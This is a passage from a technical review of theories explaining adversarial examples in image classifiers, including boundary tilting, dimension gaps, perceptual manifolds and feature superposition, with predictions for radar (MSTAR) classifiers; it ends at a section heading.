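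Tanay and Griffin object that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. The success of one-step attacks is also hard to reconcile with tiny pockets. A single straight step should rarely land in such a pocket, yet FGSM, a one-step attack, fooled a deep network on most handwritten digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' test.

### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation does not depend on pockets. The decision boundary separates the classes where the data lie, but it also extends into space that contains no data, where it can run almost parallel to the manifold.

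Suppose an image has only two pixels. The positive class lies at (1, 0) and the negative class at (−1, 0), so the data vary only in x₁. A classifier with the boundary

x₁ + 10x₂ = 0

gives the two points scores of 1 and −1 and labels both correctly. The distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is

|1 + 10 × 0| / √(1² + 10²) = 1/√101 ≈ 0.1.

The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.99, −0.099), so almost all of the attack's change is to x₂, the pixel that never varies. The boundary x₁ = 0 is just as accurate and lies ten times as far away. If the 10 is replaced with 100, the distance falls to 0.01 and the classifier still makes no errors on the data.

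Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. In this example, the angle is 84° out of a possible 90°.

Variation in x₂ would limit the tilt. If x₂ varied normally with a standard deviation of 0.03, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the tilted classifier would mislabel about one point in 2,300. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would mislabel 16%, which would push training strongly toward another boundary. Tanay and Griffin derived a general formula for this effect. In their example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

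They also explain why training would tilt a boundary. Support vector machines, linear classifiers that maximise the gap between classes, have a regularisation setting that penalises large weights. Under a strong penalty, the classifier compares an image with the two class averages. Under a weak one, it uses low-variance directions to fit chance patterns in the training set, which produces strong adversarial examples. Some tilt is worthwhile if it improves accuracy on new images, but tilt from overfitting does not.

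In another experiment, Tanay and Griffin trained a support vector machine on images with random noise in the left half and solid black or white in the right half. The classifier gave the noisy half weights near zero. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker had to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. The classifier had no adversarial examples, even though it was linear and had 10,000 inputs.

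The evidence for tilting in deep networks is less direct. Tanay and Griffin point out that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine noise. Their mathematics covers only the linear case. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions, which would explain why adversarial examples for networks trained this way lie closer to the manifold.

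### Weights that training never changes

Tilt can also come from the random weights a model starts training with. In the two-pixel example, x₂ is zero in every training image. Gradient descent changes the weight on x₂ in proportion to x₂, so that weight keeps its random starting value.

Leftover weights that each have little effect can do harm when there are thousands of them. Suppose an image has one useful pixel with a weight of 1 and 10,000 pixels that are always zero, each with a leftover weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε, choosing each direction by the sign of the pixel's weight, can shift the score by ε(1 + 10,000 × 0.01), or 101ε. A change of about 0.01 per pixel is then enough to move the image (1, 0, 0, …) to the boundary.

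Longer training reduces this weakness because, under the usual loss, the useful weights keep growing while the leftover weights stay the same. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) conclude that leftover weights cannot be the main cause, since their influence disappears once training has converged, and they look for a weakness that remains after that point.

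### The dimension-gap theorem

The model has two classes made up of k clusters. The signal in each cluster has d intrinsic dimensions, and a distance-preserving transformation places it in a D-dimensional space. The dimension gap is g = D − d. Each cluster has its own small, fixed offset, drawn at random with standard deviation τ in each of the D directions. The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence.

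The theorem states that, for a typical input, there is very probably a perturbation z that points off the manifold, changes the label and satisfies

‖z‖₂ = O( d / (c√(kgτ²)) ) and ‖z‖∞ = O( d√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ) ).

Here c is the share of clusters that belong to the rarer class, and O means "at most a constant times". These are upper limits on the size of the smallest successful attack, which may be smaller. They require nearly perpendicular cluster centres and τ² at most of order d/D. If τ² equals d/D, the limit on total length levels off as the gap g grows, while the limit on the change per pixel shrinks roughly as 1/√g. Quadrupling the number of pixels then about halves the per-pixel limit, which is close to the √n rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

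The offsets are necessary because if τ were zero, both limits would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The theorem therefore requires directions in which clusters differ slightly, not ones in which the data are constant. Those differences help to predict the label, which brings the theorem close to the account based on non-robust features.

Haldar and colleagues used three methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension of two standard datasets. The estimates were 13 to 38 for MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image. They then widened the gap between intrinsic dimension and pixel count by adding a grey border, which carries no information, to MNIST digits. As the border grew, smaller perturbations fooled the networks, until the required 2-norm levelled off. In a test on photographs of dogs and churches, networks trained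 on 320 × 320 images were easier to fool than those trained on 64 × 64 images, although the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed (22.75 against 20.88 by one method).

These experiments can't separate the effect of the dimension gap from that of the number of inputs, because the two are nearly equal when the intrinsic dimension is about 20 and the image has 307,200 values. A larger image also doesn't always make a classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a support vector machine on each size. The 2-norm of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, nearly in proportion to the side length, so the change per pixel stayed about the same.

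Unlike a simple count of pixels, the theorem takes into account d, the intrinsic dimension of the data. A network should be harder to fool when d is larger, and Haldar and colleagues saw this in a simulation that kept D at 2,000 and varied d. Other theorists disagree. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) cites a theoretical paper by Amsaleg and colleagues titled *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*. If radar images have a higher intrinsic dimension than photographs, radar networks should be harder to fool according to the first theory and easier to fool according to the second.

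### Slow convergence off the manifold

Full convergence is a strong assumption. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* that ordinary training stops well short of it and that this contributes to models' fragility. They use "off-manifold" for directions in which the data vary little, whether or not those directions are useful.

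Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and is enough to distinguish most cases, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less and distinguishes the rest. A network learns to use wing length faster than it learns to use beaks.

The delay occurs because gradient descent uses one step size for all directions. The steps have to be short enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the one with the highest variance, and this makes them too short for the other directions. If σ∥ and σ⊥ are the standard deviations on and off the manifold, the number of steps needed off the manifold grows as (σ∥/σ⊥)², so a ratio of 10 means about 100 times as many steps. Haldar and colleagues proved this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. They also showed that the loss falls quickly to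 a level set by the overlap between the classes in the high-variance directions, then falls slowly. Training can therefore appear complete while the boundary still lies close to the data.

This seems to contradict boundary tilting, the view that adversarial examples arise when a classifier puts too much weight on low-variance directions. But whether a low-variance direction is useful depends on how far apart the classes are along it. Beaks clearly separate birds from insects, although neither group varies much in that respect, so a robust classifier should rely on them. In the two-pixel example, the classes do not differ in x₂, so any weight on it only helps the attacker.

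Second-order optimization methods adjust the step to the curvature in each direction, which should remove the delay. In a preprint of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), the group trained small convolutional networks for up to 1,000 epochs, with and without K-FAC, an approximate second-order method. The loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under attack kept rising, much faster with K-FAC. With an infinity-norm budget of 0.3, the K-FAC networks kept about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% on MNIST for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the group trained for 4,000 epochs without K-FAC and reached about 60% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 47% for a published adversarially trained network.

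These figures would be remarkable if they held up under stronger attacks, but the group tested only PGD. Very long training makes a network extremely confident, which can push the gradient of the loss so close to zero that PGD no longer finds a useful direction. An attack on the raw scores, or one that needs no gradients, would show whether the robustness is real. The result also conflicts with the finding of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that their networks became much less robust when training continued past the lowest training loss.

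The improvement disappeared with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network using averages over a batch of training images. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the kind of boundary that networks with batch normalization tend to learn, which gives all training points similar margins instead of maximizing the smallest margin. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) had already argued that the technique makes networks fragile. Since the standard versions of ResNet and DenseNet use it, many radar classifiers would probably gain nothing from longer training.

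### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether a network can be fooled by realistic images, which lie on the data manifold, or only by images that leave it. They used a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, made by a program that shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For any altered image, they could therefore search for the closest image the program could have produced.

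For ordinary adversarial examples, the closest image on the manifold was almost always the original letter, so the perturbations left the manifold nearly at right angles. This is weaker evidence for the off-manifold view than it seems, because almost any perturbation would do the same. If an image has 784 pixels and the manifold has six dimensions, on average less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold.

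Stutz and colleagues searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the settings of the program that generated the letters, instead of the pixels, and looking for letters that the network got wrong. They found some, though these were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also found on-manifold examples for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, using generative models to approximate the manifold. Typical changes removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

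As the training set grew, these on-manifold examples became rarer and ordinary test error fell with them, but success rates for normal attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold examples are simply generalisation errors that an attacker has searched for. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues make a similar distinction in the abstract of *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, reporting that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training on on-manifold examples improves generalisation.

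*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites the on-manifold examples as proof that the manifold account is incomplete, and proposes an explanation based on perceptual manifolds, the sets of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class. The objection is right about adversarial examples in general. It is weaker for the faint, noise-like perturbations used on photographs and radar images, because on-manifold changes are a different kind of error with a different remedy.

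In radar, an on-manifold adversarial example would be a real image of a vehicle that the network mislabels, perhaps taken at an angle between those of two training images. Because MSTAR covers almost every degree around each vehicle and classifiers correctly label nearly all its test images, such errors should be rare under the conditions in which MSTAR was collected and more common at new sites or steeper viewing angles.

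### A prediction about speckle

Speckle makes nearly every pixel of a radar image vary, which should limit how far the boundary can tilt. This is a prediction from the tilting argument, not a measured result.

Suppose speckle is independent from pixel to pixel with standard deviation s. Its standard deviation along any direction in image space is then also s. A linear classifier that mislabels only about one speckled image in a thousand must keep the average image of the class about 3s from the boundary. An attacker with a budget of ε per pixel can move an image of 16,384 pixels by up to 128ε. Speckle therefore guarantees protection only against budgets smaller than

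ε = 3s/128.

On a logarithmic scale, speckle in an unaveraged image has a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB. If the scale spans 40 dB, the standard deviation as a fraction of the scale, s, is 0.14, and speckle protects against changes of up to 0.0033, or less than one grey level out of 255. On a linear scale, grass whose echoes are 40 dB weaker than the brightest point has an s of about 0.005, which protects against changes of only 0.03 grey levels. Li, Huang and colleagues' attacks on MSTAR allowed changes of about 2.5 grey levels. Speckle may therefore make radar classifiers slightly harder to fool, but it should not stop attacks of the usual size. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on random noise hardly helped against FGSM.

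The shadow behind a vehicle may be a weak spot because a dark shadow hardly varies on a linear scale, so training does little to limit the network's response to it. The shadow always falls on the side away from the radar, so some pixels are dark in most images. Stutz and colleagues describe a similar case in handwritten characters, where some background pixels never change and any attack that alters them leaves the manifold.

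On a logarithmic scale, the spread of speckle doesn't depend on brightness, so shadow should be as grainy as grass unless the conversion sets everything below some level to black. On a linear scale, an attack confined to shadow should need a smaller change than one confined to an equal area of grass, and this difference should shrink on a logarithmic scale.

Two complications could weaken the prediction. The early layers of a convolutional network apply the same filters everywhere, so filters trained to ignore speckle in grass will also ignore similar patterns in the shadow. Speckle is also partly correlated between neighbouring pixels, because MSTAR's pixels are about 0.2 m apart, closer than its resolution of 0.3 m. Speckle therefore varies less in the finest patterns, and an attacker could use those even in grass. This may partly explain why JPEG compression, which removes fine detail,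 weakened PGD so much in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### Measuring the dimension of radar data

Several radar studies are relevant to intrinsic dimension, but they concern simulated images or extracted features. Williams and Clark (1996), in *Evaluation of SAR ATR*, estimated the dimension of synthetic radar images. *Bistatic SAR ATR* (2011) simulated a radar with its transmitter and receiver in different places and found that about 20 principal components (the directions of greatest variance) accounted for 99% of the variance. Abdelrahman and Ertin (2015), in *Mixture of factor analyzers models of appearance manifolds for resolved SAR targets*, cite earlier work in which the positions of a target's scattering points lay on a low-dimensional manifold. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) uses real satellite images, but they are optical, and it measures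 the dimension of image encoders' outputs.

We can learn little about adversarial examples from the fact that 20 components explain 99% of the variance, because an attacker is most interested in the remaining 1%, which may be spread over thousands of directions. Measured images also contain speckle, which would raise the number of components needed to explain 99%.

A common alternative counts neighbours. In a dataset with d intrinsic dimensions, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows as rᵈ, so doubling the distance takes in four times as many images if d is 2 and eight times as many if d is 3. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024), which compares natural and medical images, gives the resulting estimate as

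d̂ = [ 1/(N(k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log( Tₖ(xᵢ) / Tⱼ(xᵢ) ) ]⁻¹.

Here N is the number of images, Tⱼ(xᵢ) is the distance from image xᵢ to its j-th nearest neighbour, and j runs from 1 to k − 1. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) used this estimator and found that standard photograph datasets have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than each image has pixels.

*The intrinsic dimensionality of spectro-polarimetric data*, a study of light spectra, found that noise pushes the estimated intrinsic dimension towards the ambient dimension and is extremely difficult to tell from real structure. Speckle would probably have a similar effect, so a high estimate for MSTAR need not mean that the vehicles themselves vary in many ways.

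Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to images of the handwritten digit 1 and got values from 8 to 85. For pictures of a sculpted face that varied in only three ways, the values ran from 3.5 to 26. *3L-D* (2026) used two methods on images taken at six light levels, and one was unstable at some levels. MSTAR's small size is another problem. Its standard training set has 2,747 images, and halving the typical distance between neighbours in d dimensions takes 2ᵈ times as many, or about a million times as many if d is 20.

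Researchers could test for tilting without estimating the dimension by comparing how much clean images vary along each adversarial perturbation with how much they vary along random directions. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related result for CLIP's internal representations of photographs, where attacks put more energy into directions that clean images rarely use. The same comparison on pixels, with matched networks for MSTAR and photographs, would show whether attacks on both sensors favour low-variance directions. On MSTAR, researchers could also measure the shadow and the grass separately.

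## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

A classifier labels every possible image, including the vast majority that look like noise to a person. The region it assigns to each class therefore extends far beyond the real images of that class. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a region can pass close to nearly every point even if random sampling almost never lands in it. Some researchers think this geometry causes adversarial examples.

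### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The search never left the sphere, so these errors lie on the data manifold.

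Gilmer and colleagues proved that no classifier can do much better unless it makes fewer errors. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so the limit is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.018 in the 16,384 dimensions of an MSTAR image. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance.

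Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. A classifier's errors would be as far as possible from everything else if they all lay in a round cap at one pole. But even a cap that holds only 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, so it is close to almost every point.

The argument applies to any architecture, provided the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect classifier for the same task. The classifier links points within a set distance of each other, so points on the inner sphere form one large cluster while points on the outer sphere stay isolated. A small perturbation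 doesn't change this.

### Why real images may not meet the assumptions

Real images don't spread evenly over a sphere. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors could lie far from most of the data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits overall. An ordinary convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times as far away as the network's.

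Later work tested this on more datasets. A dataset is called concentrated if every set that holds a small share of the data, such as 1%, lies close to almost all the rest. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate this from samples. The quantity of interest is

h(α, ε) = min over sets E with μ(E) ≥ α of μ(E_ε).

If a classifier gets a share α of the data wrong, concentration limits its robust accuracy to at most 1 − h(α, ε), where h(α, ε) is the smallest share of the data that can lie within a distance ε of a set of errors that large. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) reports that concentration would allow more than 93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Actual networks fall well short of that, so Prescott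 and colleagues ruled out concentration as the main cause of adversarial examples. Their result shows that a set of errors allowing this accuracy exists, but perhaps no training method can find a classifier that makes only those errors.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about image size. Enlarging images by copying pixels makes ordinary networks easier to fool, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found. But Shafahi and colleagues proved for MNIST digits that the limit on the best possible classifier's robustness stays the same per pixel, so the extra fragility comes from training. They also compared digits of 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same number of input values. The photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training, and they attribute part of this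 to the greater variety of the photographs.

Pal and colleagues, whose work Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a share of image space that shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Photographs appear to meet this condition, so high-dimensional geometry alone doesn't make robust image classifiers impossible. The fragility of networks must therefore involve how they classify the parts of image space that contain no data.

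### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how networks divide up that space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to c:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

D is the number of input values, and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. Despite the name, this set need not be a thin surface. For a standard network, most images in the set look like noise.

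Salvatore and colleagues sample the set by starting from an image of random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They change the image in the direction that most quickly raises log p(c | x), clip pixel values to the permitted range, and repeat until the probability passes 0.9. They then use two methods to estimate the dimension of the set from up to a million such images.

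The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all the variance.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates a set's dimension, d, by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The chance that the second distance is more than m times the first is m⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away for a quarter of points in two dimensions, but for only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Like other neighbour-based estimates, this one needs far more samples as d grows, so it gives only lower limits on the dimension of the networks' sets.

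| Network | Input values | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, photographs | Two neighbours, network's set | Two neighbours, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | | |
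| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so its set consists of images whose similarity to a text prompt is at least 0.6. The set for a prompt of random letters had about the same dimension as the sets for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both kinds of set looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap in dimension between the images a network assigns to a class and real photographs of that class "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that if the set of images a network labels "cat" nearly fills image space, every picture of a dog must lie close to that set, so a small perturbation can move the picture into it.

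### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the set with a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and has its centre at a random point. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In D − d directions the ellipsoid has no thickness, so each adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of this distance outside the ellipsoid counts.

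For CIFAR-10, an ellipsoid with 20 dimensions lies at a squared distance of about 510 from a random image. To model a standard network, Salvatore and colleagues used a 3,072-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, so that its volume roughly matched their estimate for the network's set. In simulation, its squared distance from a random image was about 50. The formula gives only about 11 for the same radii because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

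Neither value is small enough to explain real attacks. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The model shows how dimension could matter, but it doesn't reproduce the fragility of real networks.

An ellipsoid's distance depends as much on its size as on its dimension. Even with all 3,072 dimensions, an ellipsoid whose radii were all 1 would lie at a squared distance of about 470, almost as far away as the 20-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues accept that dimension alone can't determine the distance.

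### The test on 18 networks

If networks are fragile because the set of images they assign to each class has high dimension, that set should have lower dimension in more robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Both estimates of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although the networks were not trained to reduce dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

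Participation ratios don't fall in proportion to gains in robustness. One network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become considerably more robust while the sets of images it assigns to some classes stay close to full dimension. The most robust networks averaged about 250, still roughly 25 times the value for photographs.

A few samples from the most robust networks resembled real objects. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable. The sets for these three classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Even in robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

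Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far the search moved each noise image before it reached the set. The squared distance was near zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. The search doesn't take the shortest route, so these are upper limits on the shortest distance. The figure of 600 exceeds 512, the most the ellipsoid model allows for CIFAR-10 at any dimension. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances that closely followed the same pattern.

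### Cause or restatement

The participation ratio depends heavily on the starting noise. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, but a finite sample underestimates its dimension. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's image size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's. These values almost match the measurements for the standard networks. The samples for these networks probably need so little change to reach 90% confidence that they are still essentially the starting noise.

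For standard networks, then, a high participation ratio mostly means that the set lies close to every starting point. This is nearly equivalent to the fact that needs explaining, which is that a small perturbation can produce any label. The method also partly creates the link between dimension and distance, because the search has to change the noise more when the network is robust. These larger changes imprint the patterns the network responds to most strongly on the samples, which lowers their dimension.

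The confidence threshold may also exaggerate the trend. When robust networks classify a photograph correctly, they typically give the correct class only 60% to 70% probability, so a 90% threshold excludes most of those photographs from their sets. CLIP's threshold of 0.6 is stricter still, since real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple prompt. Repeating the test with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

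The comparison with people is also uneven, because the 10 to 20 dimensions describe a collection of photographs, whereas the network's set includes every image the network assigns to the class. People still recognise a cat when every pixel carries a little independent noise, so the full set of images that people call cats extends in all 3,072 directions. The figures for photographs may also be too low. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) tested estimators on artificial images of known dimension and concluded that common methods underestimate it.

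An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. It measured nearly the same sets by cutting image space with random flat slices and searching each slice for an image that the network assigns to the class. If a slice needs d* dimensions before the search usually succeeds, the set has an effective dimension of D − d*. In a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000. The dimension was higher in wider networks and networks trained on more images, and networks with higher dimension were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions.

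Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies, but the later paper doesn't discuss the conflict. The two results are compatible if dimension rises with ordinary accuracy among normally trained networks and falls when adversarial training pushes the sets away from the data. Dimension would then depend on how a network was trained, so it wouldn't be a general measure of fragility.

Measurements near real images avoid the problem of starting from noise. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from each direction to the next, and it usually stayed small between the chosen directions too. Adversarial training moved the boundary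 away and flattened it, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture. Adversarial examples therefore fill large continuous regions around an image, as the new hypothesis requires. But 50 directions cover a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space, and the measurements don't show why the boundary is so close.

To test whether high dimension causes fragility, researchers would need to change the dimension without adversarial training. They could train a network to give low confidence to noise, which should shrink its sets, and then measure its robust accuracy on photographs. Shafahi and colleagues describe a related classifier that can answer "don't know". Its class regions could be very small, but an attacker could still push a photograph out of the correct region and into "don't know". If smaller sets left robust accuracy unchanged, high dimension would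 be a symptom of fragility. If accuracy rose, that would support the hypothesis much more strongly than a correlation across 18 networks does.

### What the hypothesis predicts for radar

The hypothesis doesn't depend on the sensor, so it should apply to radar images too. The set of images that an ordinary MSTAR classifier assigns to each class should extend in most of the 16,384 directions of image space, and adversarial training should reduce the set's dimension. If the same mechanism operates in both domains, radar and photograph networks with equal robust accuracy and image size should have sets of similar dimension. A fragile radar classifier with low-dimensional sets would be evidence against the hypothesis.

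Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this kind on a SAR classifier. The experiment needs only a trained network and its gradients, but uniform noise would be a poor starting point. A million samples of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 16,100 before the search began, and the noise looks nothing like a mostly dark radar image. Also running the search from patches of real ground clutter would show how much the result depends on the noise.

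MSTAR is a useful test because it is small. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained on a few thousand CIFAR-10 images had sets of much lower dimension than networks trained on all 50,000. An MSTAR network, trained on 2,747 images, should therefore have low-dimensional sets by their measure. If it is as easy to fool as a network trained on photographs, low dimension isn't enough to make a network robust.

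The comparison with real images would also need new measurements, because the figure of 10 to 20 dimensions comes from photographs of everyday objects and scenes. *DeepSat* (2015) estimated that optical images taken from aircraft have a far higher intrinsic dimension than handwritten digits. Speckle in radar images would narrow the apparent gap in dimension between real images and the sets of images the network assigns to each class, without making the network more robust.

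## Interference between features in superposition

Neural networks seem to learn far more patterns than their layers have dimensions. They can do this through superposition, in which features share dimensions and therefore overlap. Some researchers think adversarial perturbations exploit these overlaps. If they are right, the weakness comes from how a network stores patterns, so it should appear with any sensor whose data contain more useful patterns than the network has room for.

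### Features as directions

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature was any function that turns an input into a number. Research on superposition uses the word more narrowly. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge or a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction in its activations (the outputs of its neurons). If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the activations are

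h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ.

The next layer can read the strength of feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i).

The first term is the true strength of feature j, and the sum is interference from the other features. Two features at right angles have an overlap vᵢ·vⱼ of zero and don't interfere. A layer with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores more than m features, some must interfere. The overlaps can still be small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m.

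Interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this with a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a set of constants called biases. In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

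Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts 0.81 from each of the other two. The ReLU turns negative readings into zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' false readings and also lowers the true one. This works when one feature is present at a time, but several together can produce more interference than the bias removes.

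### How small interferences add up

Suppose a target feature is absent from an image, and 50 other features each overlap it by 0.1. If one of them appears at full strength, it raises the target's reading by 0.1, and a bias of −0.1 brings the reading back to zero. If an attacker instead raises all 50 features by 0.05, each contributes only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together they raise the target's reading by 0.25. The bias reduces this to 0.15, so the next layer responds as if the target were weakly present.

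The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, with features in place of pixels. Random changes of the same size would again mostly cancel, leaving a typical effect of about 0.035, which the bias hides. Superposition also gives a reason why the target responds to unrelated features at all: the network had to fit them into the same space.

The effect grows with the ratio of features to dimensions in the layer. If the layer stores k features as directions of length 1, spread evenly over m dimensions, the squares of one feature's overlaps with all k features, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to k/m. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by a total 2-norm of ε can therefore shift one feature's reading by up to ε√(k/m), ignoring the bias and the ReLU. Without superposition, the limit is ε. Storing 100 features in 20 dimensions thus multiplies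 the limit by √5, or about 2.2.

That is a modest gain for one layer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that the effect builds up through the network, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again. Four layers that each multiplied the attacker's reach by about 2.2 would together multiply it by about 25, though gains in a real network may not simply multiply.

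### Changing superposition in toy networks

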